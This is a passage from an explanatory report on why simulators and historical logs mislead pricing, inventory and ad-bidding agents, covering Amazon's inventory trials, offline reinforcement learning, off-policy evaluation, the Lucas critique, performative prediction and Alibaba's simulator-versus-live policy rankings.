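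Ai and colleagues propose avoiding this problem by using the platform's own fee as an instrument, a variable that moves the customer's price for reasons unrelated to unexpected changes in demand. The fee works as one because the platform sets it before it learns how far that day's demand will depart from its forecast. The method works only if the model includes everything the platform used to forecast demand. In very stable markets, the platform also has to experiment by adding small random changes to the fee, which shrink over time.

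Bray and colleagues show how much estimates from past records can differ from those from an experiment. For 35 weeks, the supermarket chain set random prices for 409 products in 82 stores, mostly by multiplying the previous price by a random number between 0.8 and 1.2. Another 34 stores priced as usual. The average price elasticity, the percentage change in sales when the price rises by 1 percent, was about −2.0 when estimated from ordinary price changes in the 34 stores and −0.34 when estimated from the random prices. Before the experiment, when both groups priced as usual, the estimate for the 82 stores was −2.05. Bray and colleagues tried the standard corrections, such as controlling for promotions and using wholesale prices as an instrument, but none eliminated the difference.

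Two reviewers raised doubts about the study in The Unjournal's public evaluations, *Observational Price Variation in Scanner Data Does Not Reproduce Experimental Price Elasticities* (2026). Lars Roemheld finds the experimental elasticity of −0.34 implausible. It implies that a 20 percent price increase would reduce unit sales by about 7 percent and raise revenue by about 12 percent, which supermarkets with net margins of 2 to 3 percent would surely have noticed. Staff may not have posted all the assigned prices, or shoppers may not have noticed them. He also notes that 93 percent of the ordinary price changes were temporary reductions, which may draw attention in a way that the experiment's prices did not. The second reviewer, who is anonymous, suspects that the equation contributes to the gap between the observational and experimental estimates. It assumes the same elasticity at every price,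 but the experiment moved prices to new levels, where the true elasticity may differ. This reviewer also thinks the gap may be too large for that to explain all of it.

If the second reviewer is right, the equation was partly at fault, but the estimate from old prices still did not hold at new ones. Roemheld's objection is more serious because it would leave the old estimate intact. Neither figure is safe to put into a simple simulator. In an equation with constant elasticity and a unit cost of 10, an elasticity of −2 makes 20 the best price. With −0.34 there is no best price, because profit keeps rising with price, so an agent would choose the highest price it was allowed to set. Even an elasticity measured correctly for prices within 20 percent of current ones would lead to absurd recommendations if the equation applied it to every price.

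### Sales that hide demand

When a product sells out, as in the earlier examples, the books show sales but not demand. Statisticians call such a record censored.

Suppose demand for the shop's product at the old price is 40 on half of all days and 80 on the other half, and the owner stocks 60 units every morning. Recorded sales are 40 or 60, an average of 50, while real demand averages 60. Discarding the sell-out days makes the estimate worse, because the shop sells out on every busy day and the remaining days average 40. A simulator that replays recorded sales never sells more than 60 units a day, so stocking 80 earns no more in it than stocking 60. In the real shop, stocking 80 would sell 20 more units on half of all days, which is worth 100 a day on average. An agent trained on these records would not find that profit, and because it would order less, the sales records used to refit the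 simulator later would miss even more demand.

Without further assumptions, such records only narrow demand to a range. *The Data Debt of Stockouts* (2026), an inventory study, calculates that range and finds that it widens the more closely stock levels may have depended on demand. Companies narrow it with other evidence. Alibaba, as described earlier, uses the hour at which a product sold out. *Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022), a study from Amazon, uses visits to the product's web page. If 600 visits produce 60 sales before the product sells out, one visit in ten leads to a sale. Another 200 visits after it sells out then count as 20 lost sales, for a total demand of 80.

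The correction assumes that people who visit a sold-out page would have bought at the same rate as visitors who find the product in stock. It overstates demand if the same customer returns five times to see whether the product is back. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Designs for Multi-Item Multi-Period Inventory Control*, add that customers who find an empty shelf may buy a substitute, give up or come back later, which is hard to model reliably. A shop without a website has no page visits to count.

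### A wrong demand forecast for a flight

The cost of a wrong parameter can depend heavily on whether it is too high or too low, as an experiment in airline pricing shows. *Revenue Management without Demand Forecasting* (Eren, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), from the pricing-software company PROS, simulates a flight with 100 seats on which bookings open 300 days before departure. About three potential passengers arrive each day. The standard method uses a dynamic program, which works backwards from the day of departure, to calculate a bid price for every combination of seats left and days left. The bid price is the revenue the airline expects to lose later by selling one seat now, and the fare follows from it. The program needs an arrival rate, which in practice comes from a forecast.

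Eren and colleagues tested the effect of a single wrong parameter by varying the real arrival rate from half to one and a half times the forecast, in 500 scenarios of 500 flights each. The rest of the program was correct. With a correct forecast, the program earned the maximum. It also stayed close to the maximum when far fewer passengers arrived than forecast, because the right bid price on a flight with plenty of empty seats is usually zero, and almost any method finds it. When many more passengers arrived than forecast, the loss grew quickly, because the program sold too many seats cheaply early on and had too few left for people who would have paid more.

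Eren and colleagues compared this with a method that uses no demand forecast. It sorts the fares of each past flight from highest to lowest and takes them as the values of the first remaining seat, the second, and so on. A five-seat flight that sold tickets at 80, 70 and 90 gives the values 90, 80, 70, 0 and 0. A neural network then learns these values for every number of seats and days left. This method stayed within 1 percent of the maximum at every level of demand in the 500 scenarios. Its seat values change steeply around the usual number of seats left, so fares rise quickly when bookings run ahead of normal. In separate tests with unchanged demand, it earned 0.46 percent less than the maximum on average, a small loss in return for protection against a bad forecast.

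However, the passengers were simulated, and both methods knew exactly how willing they were to pay. The experiment therefore tests an error in the number of customers but not an error in their sensitivity to price, which is the error that cost the shop 225 a day.

### Amazon's orders that never fully arrived

The clearest live evidence on a missing mechanism comes from two successive simulators built at Amazon. In the first, the agent chose how many units to order each week, and Madeka and colleagues replayed each product's recorded demand, prices and costs. Replaying this data is valid as long as the agent's orders do not affect it. Delivery times were random, but every order arrived complete and in one shipment.

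In simulated tests on 19 weeks of later data, the agent earned 79 percent of what a planner with perfect foresight would have earned. The standard rule, which orders up to a target stock level, ordered more and earned 65 percent. Madeka and colleagues warned that such comparisons could mislead if the simulator differed systematically from reality. If real suppliers deliver only part of an order, for example, a policy that always buys more may do better because it holds spare stock.

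Madeka and colleagues then ran a live trial. They divided 10,000 products at random between the agent and the existing ordering system, and ran the trial for 26 weeks. Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues (2024), in *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics*, report that the agent's orders were 31.1 percent larger than the existing system's and its inventory was 15.2 percent lower. Neither sales nor reward changed significantly. (Madeka and colleagues had put the fall in inventory at 12 percent, give or take 6.)

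This combination makes little sense in the first simulator. Units that arrive must either be sold or stay in stock, so 31 percent more deliveries with unchanged sales would have filled the warehouses. The most likely explanation is that much of the extra quantity never arrived and the agent kept reordering to make up for the shortfall.

The retailer's purchase records show what the simulator had left out. Suppliers often split an order into several shipments, spread over weeks, and sometimes send only part of it. Another program also rounds the agent's orders up to a minimum quantity or a full case, so more can arrive than the agent asked for. Andaz and colleagues describe deliveries with the formula

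units arriving j weeks after the order = min(supply, order) × share_j

where "supply" is the most the supplier can send and the shares over all weeks add up to 1. Suppose the agent orders 120 units of a product that sells 40 a week, the supplier has only 90, and the shares are 50, 30 and 20 percent. Shipments of 45, 27 and 18 units arrive in three successive weeks. The shop sells 40, then 32, then 18, and loses 30 sales. In the first simulator, all 120 units arrive together and the shop loses none.

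The supplier's stock is a censored quantity too. If an order for 100 units brings 75, the supplier had 75, but if it brings 100, the supplier had at least 100. Andaz and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to generate deliveries directly from the order and the product's history. They trained it on orders for 250,000 products and tested it on orders from the following year. The network predicted well whether an order would arrive complete. Of the orders it gave about a 25 percent chance, 24 percent did. Its predictions of quantity were less accurate, and actual deliveries ran about 6 to 15 percent above them. At forecasting delivery times alone, the network was up to 3 percent worse than a model built only for that task. It was still the better basis for a simulator because it included partial and split deliveries.

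To check the new simulator, Andaz and colleagues replayed the first trial in it. The real effect on inventory fell within the new simulator's confidence interval, and its prediction was closer than the first simulator's. They then trained new policies in it and ran two more live trials, each lasting several months and covering thousands of products.

| | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
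| Deliveries in training | Whole orders | Partial and split | Partial and split |
| Reward | No significant change | +3.5% | +2.7% |
| Sales | No significant change | +3.4% | +1.8% |
| Inventory | −15.2% | +11.1% | +3.3% |
| Order quantity | +31.1% | −7.2% | No significant change |

*(Changes relative to the existing ordering system, as reported by Andaz and colleagues.)*

For the third trial, the team chose a policy that the simulator predicted would hold about as much stock as the existing system. In the trial, it held 3.3 percent more, so a small gap remained.

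### What the three trials leave open

The second and third trials were live and randomised, so they are strong evidence that the new policies beat a well-developed ordering system on those products in those months. They are weaker evidence that the better delivery model caused the gain, because no trial compared a policy from the old simulator with one from the new. The two were compared directly only inside the new simulator, where the old policy earned 9.6 percent more than the standard rule and the new one 17.8 percent more. As Andaz and colleagues acknowledge, a policy trained in the simulator used for the test could be expected to do better. The first trial showed no significant change in reward, but that doesn't prove its true effect was zero. Still, the results fit the explanation that the better delivery model caused the gain, since the policy trained on suppliers that never fall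 short held too little stock, and the one trained on realistic suppliers held more and sold more.

The reward in these studies is sales revenue minus the cost of the units received, so it left out the storage cost of the 11.1 percent extra inventory in the second trial. Limited warehouse space could also distort the comparison between policies. Chen and colleagues show that when products share a full warehouse, and the new policy differs from the old mainly in forecasting higher or lower average demand, randomising by product tends to overestimate the benefit of switching every product. Suppose two products share 200 spaces, and the existing rule would stock 100 of each while the new one would stock 110. In a trial, the treated product gets about 105 spaces and the other about 95, so the new rule appears to improve availability. If both products switch, each gets 100, as before. How much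 this matters at Amazon depends on how full its warehouses were. Chen and colleagues' model also assumes instant deliveries, so it shows the direction of the error better than its size.

Andaz and colleagues also used the third trial to test whether their delivery network stayed accurate when an agent placed the orders. The network's errors were about as large for the agent's products as for those under the existing system, which suggests that the agent had not created conditions unfamiliar to the network. But in both groups the network predicted delivered quantities less accurately than it had on the earlier test data, which looks more like drift than a response to the agent.

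Even the improved simulator replays recorded demand, which omits another mechanism. *Outbound Modeling for Inventory Management* (2025) points out that the location of stock affects the delivery date a customer sees, and so whether they buy. Suppose 1,000 people view a product, and 6 percent buy if it can arrive tomorrow but only 5 percent if it takes four days. Moving the stock to a distant warehouse then cuts demand from 60 units to 50. A simulator that replays the 60 would miss this drop. The study therefore adjusts past demand with a model of how likely visitors are to buy under each arrangement of stock.

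## Learning from historical records

A company that doesn't trust its demand equation can train an agent on its own records instead. Those records are more useful if the agent's decisions wouldn't have changed what they measure. Customers want about as many umbrellas whether the warehouse ordered 50 or 500, so a record of demand helps evaluate an order of any size. But price affects sales, so a record of sales at a price of 20 gives little information about sales at 30.

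### Why replay works for orders

The theory behind replay comes from Madeka and colleagues, who replayed recorded demand to train an ordering agent at Amazon. It has four premises:

1. Demand, selling prices, purchase costs and delivery times do not depend on the agent's orders. Researchers call such quantities exogenous.
2. The agent's stock and reward follow from these quantities and its orders by known arithmetic.
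3. The records show the exogenous quantities completely, or the company can estimate the missing parts accurately.
4. Products are independent of one another, so each product's history counts as a separate sample.

If orders don't affect demand and the formula for profit is known, one day's record is enough to calculate the profit of every order the shop could have placed. Suppose the shop buys at 10, sells at 20 and throws away whatever is left at closing time. On a day when customers wanted 70 units, an order of 60 would have earned 600, an order of 70 would have earned 700, and an order of 80 would have earned 600. The problem therefore resembles supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer. A log of prices is much less informative, because each day shows the profit only at the price the shop charged.

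A program can also use this arithmetic to calculate how a small change in the policy's parameters would have changed profit over the whole history. Madeka and colleagues trained their agent this way, and it earned 79 percent of the perfect-foresight profit. Three standard algorithms that learned by trial and error in the same simulator earned between 71 and 78 percent. *Learning Advantage Function Surrogates via Convex Conjugate Matching* (2026) uses the same method for the first stage of training.

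Madeka and colleagues also prove how accurate replay is. Take M candidate policies, N products and T weeks, and let R be the difference between the highest and lowest possible weekly reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate satisfies

|true average reward − replayed average reward| ≤ R × T × √( ln(2M/δ) / (2N) )

With 10,000 products, 1,000 candidates and δ = 0.05, the error is at most 2.3 percent of R × T, and with a million candidates it is at most 3.0 percent. The bound covers all candidates at once, including the one with the highest score, which limits the optimizer's curse. In reinforcement learning generally, a record shows the outcome of only one sequence of actions. With two possible actions a week, there are 524,288 sequences in 19 weeks, and a learner choosing among a million policies may need about as many samples as there are sequences.

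The guarantee is less useful for forecasting profit than it looks, because the best-selling product determines R. If a bestseller can earn 100,000 a week, 2.3 percent of R is 2,300 a week per product, which may be more than a typical product earns. Estimating missing records adds an error of R × T × ε, where ε is the average error in the estimated probabilities. If ε is 0.05, this adds 5 percent of R × T, however many products there are.

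### Orders that change the records

Unlike a small shop, a large buyer cannot double its order without its supplier noticing. Suppose a factory can make 1,000 units a week and receives orders for 900, of which one retailer places 600. If the retailer's new agent raises its order to 800, the total is 1,100 and 100 units arrive late or not at all. In a replay of the historical records, all 800 arrive at the recorded price and speed. A trial on a few products would also miss the shortage if the factory could absorb the extra orders. Amazon's later model of partial deliveries covers suppliers that run short, but its formula has no term for a supplier that changes its output or prices in response to months of larger orders. Madeka and colleagues also assume that cost is proportional to order size, which rules out bulk discounts.

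Historical records contain no delivery times for weeks without an order, which is a problem even for small buyers. Madeka and colleagues therefore drew delivery times from a forecast.

The Amazon inventory study treats selling prices as exogenous, meaning the agent's orders don't affect them, because Amazon largely matches its competitors' prices. That reasoning fails for a retailer that marks down excess stock. If the agent orders 200 extra coats, the shop will sell them in January at half price, but a replay of the historical records sells them at the recorded price.

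Stock levels are harder to calculate when a company has several warehouses. *Outbound Modeling for Inventory Management* gives an example with 10 units in New York and none in Los Angeles. When four customers in Los Angeles order, their units ship across the country and New York has 6 left. If each city had started with 5, Los Angeles would have filled those orders itself and had 1 left. The records show only what happened under the old placement. Amazon's fulfilment software could calculate the results of other placements, but it is too slow for the billions of simulated runs that training requires, so the study uses a neural network trained to imitate it.

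The study proposes checking the network on new placements by replaying each visit to a product page. In the earlier example, where 50 of 1,000 visitors buy with slow delivery and 60 with fast delivery, the program keeps the 50 buyers and turns about 10 of the other 950 into buyers, so the simulated customers stay consistent with what the real ones did. The reported results cover only placements similar to past ones, so the accuracy on new placements is still unknown.

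Products are not fully independent either. Madeka and colleagues trained on 104 weeks of data, which included the same two Christmases for every product. For questions about Christmas, 10,000 products therefore provide far fewer than 10,000 independent samples.

### One lucky day in the log

When the agent sets prices, its actions change demand, so replay no longer works. The shop then has only a log whose entries each contain a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Offline reinforcement learning means learning a policy from such a log without trying anything new.

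Suppose the shop's customers buy 140 − 4 × price units a day on average. In 1,000 days, the shop charged 20 on 899 days and earned 600 a day on average. It charged 22 on 100 days and averaged 624. It charged 30 once and earned 900 because a coach party happened to stop, though that price normally earns 400. An agent that picks the price with the highest average will charge 30. If it were learning in the live shop, it would earn about 400 the next day and lower its estimate. An offline agent learns only from the records, so its estimate stays at 900.

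The value update spreads this error because Q-learning adds the discounted estimate for the best next action to each reward. With γ = 0.99, the shop's estimate for 30 becomes 900/0.01 = 90,000. The estimate for 20 then becomes 600 + 0.99 × 90,000 = 89,700, although even the best price is worth only 62,500. One lucky day at 30 has inflated the estimate for 20, which has 899 days of data. In a business with many states, the error also inflates the estimate for every state from which the agent can reach the overestimated one.

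Researchers call this extrapolation error. It is worse with neural networks, which assign values even to actions that never appear in the log. Rawat describes an early experiment in which standard algorithms trained on fixed data performed worse than the mediocre policy that had produced the data. The gap widened as the dataset grew. In *Enhancing Generative Auto-Bidding with Offline Reward Evaluation and Policy Search*, Mou, Lv and colleagues (2025) add that training is unstable because the value estimates serve as their own training targets. Their team, which works on Alibaba's advertising system, replaced the value update with a model that generates whole bidding sequences close to the recorded ones.

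### Penalising rare actions

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty that is larger when the log contains fewer examples of an action. Suppose the shop subtracts 400 divided by the square root of the number of days at each price:

| Price | Days in log | Average profit | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 899 | 600 | 13 | 587 |
| 22 | 100 | 624 | 40 | 584 |
| 30 | 1 | 900 | 400 | 500 |

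The agent now charges 20. It has avoided the bad price but also rejected 22, which really is better than 20. With 400 days at 22, that price would have scored 604 and the agent would have chosen it.

Conservative Q-learning, a widely used method, builds the penalty into training. It adds the following term to the usual prediction error:

α × [ ln Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, logged action) ]

Q(s, a) is the estimated value of action a in state s, the sum runs over all actions, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty lowers each estimate in proportion to the action's share under the logit formula and raises it in proportion to how often the action appears in the log. If the shop measures daily profit in hundreds, the three estimates are 6, 6.24 and 9. The price of 30 has a logit share of 90 percent but appears on 0.1 percent of days, so its estimate falls. The price of 20 has a logit share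 of 4 percent but appears on 90 percent of days, so its estimate rises.

Rawat tested these methods on a simulated retailer with 30 perishable units, ten possible prices and 20 periods to sell. The agents learned from records of 500 selling seasons in which a fairly good policy had set the prices. The policy learned without a penalty earned 25 percent of the maximum, and the one learned with conservative Q-learning earned 93 percent. Copying the old policy's most common price in each state earned 97 percent.

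Copying did less well in *RL4RS*, a 2021 study by Wang, Zou and colleagues at the Chinese company NetEase. They studied an item shop in an online game, where the old system recommended items one at a time for their immediate appeal. In a simulator fitted to the shop's data, conservative Q-learning earned 11 percent more than copying. *Offline Dynamic Inventory and Pricing Strategy* (2025) reports a similar pattern in simulation, where a penalty helped when the log resembled the best policy and hurt when it did not.

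A penalty cannot make up for missing data when estimating the value of an action that never appears in the log. In one of Rawat's examples, the best policy replaces a worn engine, but the log contains no replacements. The true value of replacement is 4.3, while the unpenalised method estimated 0 and conservative Q-learning estimated −2.8.

With such gaps, the log gives only a range for the value. If the shop had sold 60 units at 20 and 20 units at 30, and demand never rises with price, it would sell between 20 and 60 units at 25 and earn between 300 and 900. A cautious owner would stay at 20, while a bolder one might try 25. *A Tale of Two Cities* (2024) develops pessimistic and opportunistic rules for pricing in this situation.

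There is no single best offline algorithm. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) compared offline methods on 114 datasets from simulated control tasks and found that their ranking depended on the choice of datasets. The penalty strength, α, also needs tuning. Rawat tried values between 0.1 and 5 and settled on 0.1, because larger ones mostly reproduced the old policy. Rawat found no confirmed production system that lets an offline method of this kind act without restrictions. Meta uses conservative Q-learning only to tune the parameters of its existing bidding rule.

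### Scoring a new policy on old decisions

Choosing an algorithm or a penalty requires an estimate of what each resulting policy would earn. Off-policy evaluation makes this estimate from the log. Its basic method, importance weighting, gives more weight to logged actions that the new policy would take more often:

estimated value = (1/n) × Σ [ π(aᵢ | sᵢ) / μ(aᵢ | sᵢ) ] × rᵢ

Here n is the number of logged decisions, π and μ are the probabilities that the new and old policies take the logged action aᵢ in state sᵢ, and rᵢ is the reward that followed.

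Suppose the shop's software chose prices at random for 10,000 days, charging 30 with a probability of 1 percent, and the new policy always charges 30. The estimate of the policy's average daily earnings then uses only the roughly 100 days when the price was 30. Each of those days gets a weight of 1/0.01 = 100, and the rest get zero. If there were exactly 100 such days and they earned 400 on average, dividing the weighted total by 10,000 gives an estimate of 400. If chance had produced 110 such days with the same average, the estimate would be 440. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead removes this error and leaves a standard error of about 9, from ordinary variation in sales.

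Evaluating decisions with lasting effects takes far more data, because the weights multiply along a sequence. Suppose the old policy had a 50 percent chance of choosing the new policy's price each day. If 10,000 days of records are split into 1,000 runs of ten days, only about one run will match the new policy's prices throughout.

Companies often cap the weights to stop a few cases from dominating the estimate. According to Rawat, YouTube also uses such weights to train its recommendation policy, and loosening the cap reduced viewing time by 0.5 percent in live use. The doubly robust estimator starts from a model's prediction and corrects it with the weighted errors on logged days. If the shop's simulator predicts 800 at a price of 30, and days at that price earned on average 400 less than predicted, the corrected estimate is 400. The estimator is accurate on average if either the model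 or the probabilities are right.

Many companies never recorded how likely each past action was to be chosen, so they have to estimate those probabilities. In *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation*, estimating them raised the share of test settings in which importance weighting failed from 6.3 percent to between 37 and 63 percent. The doubly robust estimates hardly changed. The logs in this benchmark were artificial, and the largest possible weight was 50, so results could be worse on real logs with rarer actions.

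### Reasons the log does not contain

Suppose the owner chose prices by hand and charged 30 only on the 100 days when a conference was in town. Each conference brought 20 extra sales a day, so the shop sold 40 units a day at 30 and earned 800. The log doesn't include conferences. Importance weighting with a 1 percent probability of charging 30 on any day gives an estimate of 800, although a price of 30 earns only 400 on ordinary days. The real probability was 100 percent on conference days and zero on other days. The shop has no data on what a price of 30 earns on an ordinary day, and no weighting can supply it.

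The confounding that distorted the demand slope in busy weeks can also distort the estimate of a policy's value. Rawat simulated a shop that was more likely to offer promotions when customers were in a good mood, but the shop's log did not record mood. Good moods usually coincided with good market conditions, which raised sales. The more strongly mood influenced the promotions, the more the ordinary estimate overstated their success. Four statistical corrections removed most or all of the error, but each needs extra variables that Rawat had built into the simulation. A business usually can't confirm that it has such variables. It is safer to let software choose some actions at random and record their probabilities, as YouTube does with its recommendations.

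### Tests of offline scores

Estimators can rank policies badly even when the log is perfectly randomised. Rawat simulated a seller that chooses among six discounts, from none to 25 percent. Customers remember past discounts and buy less when the current one is smaller than they expect. The best of six candidate policies never offered a discount. A model-based estimator using logs of random discounts ranked the policies in an order almost unrelated to the true one (correlation −0.04, where 1 is a perfect match). The customers in the log had come to expect discounts, so it contained few examples of customers who expected none. Importance weighting also failed, because its estimate for the best policy effectively used only 1.5 of 500 logged sequences. The model-based estimator's correlation rose to 0.70 when the log combined seven past policies that had created different expectations.

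Wang and colleagues compared offline scores with a live test that lasted a month. Importance weighting gave one policy a score of 131 times the old system's performance, which is absurd. The doubly robust scores looked plausible but ranked the three policies that went live in the wrong order:

| Training algorithm | Doubly robust score | Reward in simulator | Live sales value |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.24 | 320 | 1.24 |
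| A2C | 0.77 | 282 | 1.19 |
| DQN | 1.43 | 226 | 1.14 |

*(The doubly robust scores are relative to the logged policy, and the live figures are relative to the previous recommender.)*

The simulator ranked all three correctly and placed the previous recommender last. A random ranking of four systems would be right one time in 24, so this result is encouraging but not conclusive. The comparison is not entirely fair to the doubly robust scores, because they were for recommending a single page, while the live test covered several pages in sequence.

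*A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (Konishi, 2026) shows that offline scores can identify the better of two policies more reliably than a live test, even though each score is less accurate. Both scores come from the same log, so their errors tend to go in the same direction and partly cancel. If each offline score has a standard error of 10 and the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference is 4.5. A live test on two separate groups of customers, with a standard error of 5 for each group, gives a difference with a standard error of 7.1. The advantage disappears if the errors depend on the policy. In Rawat's random-discount log, the model-based estimator undervalued the policy with no discounts by 0.23 and overvalued the one that maximised immediate profit by 0.19, which was enough to reverse their order.

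## Customers and competitors that react to the agent

Suppose the shop has a rival across the street, and the shop's daily sales are

100 − 10 × own price + 8 × rival's price

A shop and its rival both charge 20, so the shop sells 60 units and makes a profit of 600. The owner knows exactly how the shop's sales depend on the two prices and trains an agent in a simulator that holds the rival's price at 20. Simulated sales are then 260 − 10 × price, and the agent chooses a price of 18, which sells 80 units and makes a profit of 640.

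For the first week, the live shop earns 640 a day. Then the rival cuts its price to 18 as well. The shop's sales fall to 64 units a day and its daily profit falls to 512, which is 88 less than before it had an agent. These losses cancel the extra 280 earned in the first week in just over three days.

The simulator has a missing reaction, meaning that it treats the rival's price as fixed when that price responds to the policy. A short trial of the new price would reveal an ordinary model mismatch, but here a one-week trial at 18 would have confirmed the forecast. The failure also differs from drift, because the rival would have stayed at 20 if the shop had. Strictly speaking, the missing equation for the rival's behaviour is a flaw in the simulator's structure, but it has no effect until the shop changes its price.

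### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas stated the problem in general form in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Governments at the time used equations fitted to past data to forecast the effects of new tax and monetary policies. Lucas's argument has two premises:

1. The fitted equations summarise the decisions of people who pursue their own aims and act on what they expect the government to do.
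2. When the government changes its policy, people's expectations change, and so do their decisions.

A change of policy therefore also changes the equations, so equations fitted under the old policy predict poorly under the new one. They may still forecast well while the policy stays the same.

The same argument applies to a shop and its customers. Suppose the shop had occasionally cut its price to 16 for a day without warning and sold 110 units each time, for a profit of 660. An agent trained on these records discounts every Friday and expects to earn 60 more a week. Customers learn the pattern, and 30 of Thursday's 60 buyers start waiting for Friday. Thursday's profit falls by 300 and Friday's rises by another 180, so the shop earns 60 a week less than it would without discounts. The figure of 110 units was accurate only for surprise discounts.

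Lucas's critique matters less when customers have no expectations about the shop's policy. Tourists who visit once have no expectations about Fridays, so an equation fitted to their purchases could still hold after the change. Lucas's argument also gives no estimate of how large the error will be. His remedy was to model things that do not depend on the policy, such as people's tastes, and derive their behaviour from those. The shop would have to estimate how much its customers dislike waiting a day and how quickly they notice a pattern, and it could get both wrong.

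### Performative prediction and retraining

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave a mathematical version in *Performative Prediction*. It makes no assumption about expectations, so it also covers a rival whose software matches prices automatically. It assumes that the distribution of data depends on which model is deployed. A model is performatively stable if it is the best choice for the data that its own deployment produces. It is performatively optimal if no other model would do better when each is judged on the data its own deployment produces.

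Suppose the rival always matches the shop's price but never charges more than 20. Each month, the owner enters the rival's latest price in the simulator and retrains the agent.

| Round | Rival's price in simulator | Agent's price | Simulated profit | Live profit after rival responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 18 | 640 | 512 |
| 2 | 18 | 17.20 | 518 | 472 |
| 3 | 17.20 | 16.88 | 473 | 456 |
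| Limit | 16.67 | 16.67 | 444 | 444 |

The sim-to-real gap shrinks to zero while profit falls to 156 below its original level, so an owner who watched only the forecast error would think the system was improving. The price is stable at 16.67, although the optimal price is 20, because the simulator now forecasts profit correctly and further retraining changes nothing. The rival would match any cut, and an increase would send customers to the rival.

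Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε is how far the data move for each unit of change in the model, β is how much the slope of the training loss changes for each unit of change in the data, and γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. For the shop, the loss is negative profit. The rival changes its price one for one with the shop's (ε = 1), β is 8 and γ is 20. The product εβ/γ is 0.4, so each round of retraining reduces the distance to the stable price to 40 percent of what it was. If the product were above 1, retraining might never settle.

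The theorem assumes that the data depend only on the model now in use. A rival that kept its price at 16.67 after the shop returned to 20 would violate this assumption. The shop would then sell 33 units and earn 333 a day, so reversing a bad policy would not undo the damage.

### Price tests that move together

The rival may also be learning. *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (Light and Wang, 2026) analyses a market in which every seller runs small price tests, fits a straight demand line to the results and moves its price part of the way towards the best one on that line. Each seller may see only some of its rivals' prices. If an unseen rival's test prices tend to rise and fall with the seller's own, they confound the seller's demand line, as the busy weeks did in the earlier example.

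Suppose that whenever the shop's test price is 1 higher, the rival's is on average 0.5 higher. The shop then measures a demand slope of 10 − 8 × 0.5 = 6 instead of 10, and underestimates how sensitive its customers are to price. If the rival has the same costs and makes the same mistake, both end up charging 20. If their tests were independent, both would measure the right slope and end up at 16.67, the competitive price (a Nash equilibrium, where neither gains by changing its price alone). If their tests were perfectly synchronised, both would charge 30, the price a single owner of both shops would choose.

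Sellers' price tests can line up without any agreement between them. Light and Wang point out that Amazon limits how often sellers' software may query and update prices, which pushes many sellers to update in batches at the same times. They also note that some sellers use the same pricing software. The error can also push prices below the competitive level, for example in some markets where small sellers all watch one large seller. These results are mathematical, hold under certain conditions on demand, and include no measurements from a live market. They still mean that a demand slope from a carefully randomised test is reliable only while rivals keep behaving as they did during the test.

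### Alibaba's simulated and live rankings

The most direct evidence from a live business comes from Alibaba's advertising system. *Sustainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Auto-bidding* (Mou, Huo and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company's simulator differs from its real auctions, which have two stages. In the first, screening, the platform roughly estimates how much an advertising slot is worth to each of about a million advertisers and lets about a hundred through. In the second, the auction, it estimates the slot's value to those advertisers more carefully and sells it to the one whose bid, weighted by that value, is highest.

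The simulator replays only the auction stage, because screening produces too much data to store and replay. Suppose an advertiser has to bid at least 8 to pass the screening for a certain slot and at least 6 to win the auction. A bid of 7 wins in the simulator but never reaches the auction on the live platform. The simulator can also miss slots that the advertiser could win. If a slot requires a bid of 12 to pass the screening and the advertiser used to bid 10, the slot is missing from the advertiser's records, so a bid of 13 cannot win it in the simulator.

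The simulator also keeps the market price of every slot at its recorded value, although the real price depends on all the bids. This matters most when a platform gives the same policy to thousands of competing advertisers. Suppose one advertiser bids 10 for a slot, another bids 8, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. A new policy raises both bids by 10 percent. When the simulator replays the winner's history, the price is still 8, but in the live auction it is 8.80.

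Mou and colleagues also built an artificial market of 100 advertisers and trained one of them while the other 99 kept their bidding rules unchanged. Market prices still moved as the trained agent changed its bids. Agents trained in this market earned more than agents trained in a replay of it.

They then compared ten policies in the simulator and in live A/B tests, which assign different policies to different advertisers at the same time. A policy's simulated score is the value it won as a share of the most it could have won with perfect foresight.

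| Policy | Simulated score | Simulated rank | Live result | Live rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9118 | 1 | −2.50% | 9 |
| 2 | 0.8731 | 2 | +3.10% | 6 |
| 3 | 0.8656 | 3 | −3.20% | 10 |
| 4 | 0.8656 | 4 | +1.20% | 7 |
| 5 | 0.8594 | 5 | +4.30% | 2 |
| 6 | 0.8563 | 6 | +4.30% | 2 |
| 7 | 0.8535 | 7 | +4.40% | 1 |
| 8 | 0.8434 | 8 | −1.50% | 8 |
| 9 | 0.8428 | 9 | +3.60% | 5 |
| 10 | 0.8111 | 10 | +3.80% | 4 |

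The policy that ranked first in the simulator came ninth in the live tests, and the one that ranked seventh came first. The rank correlation between the simulator and live rankings is about −0.5, where −1 would be an exact reversal. The top-ranked policy had a clear lead in the simulator, but a company that launched it would have lost 2.5 percent.

With only ten policies, two unrelated rankings would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about one time in six. A rough 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.85 to 0.2. The data are therefore strong evidence that the simulator does not rank these policies well, but they do not show that it tends to rank them backwards. The live results are also noisy, and the comparison gives no error margins to show how much. In a separate live test, Mou and colleagues trained one method with ten random seeds and got results between −0.53 and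 +3.01 percent.

The conclusion is also limited because all ten policies scored above 0.8. According to Mou and colleagues, a score below 0.7 can indicate that a policy will do badly live, but a score above 0.8 does not guarantee that it will do well. The simulator can therefore still reject bad policies even if it cannot choose among good ones. The comparison also does not show how much of the reversal came from the missing reaction and how much from the missing screening stage, which is ordinary model mismatch. The NetEase simulator described earlier ranked its four recommendation systems correctly, but it modelled an item shop inside a game, where no other sellers were bidding.

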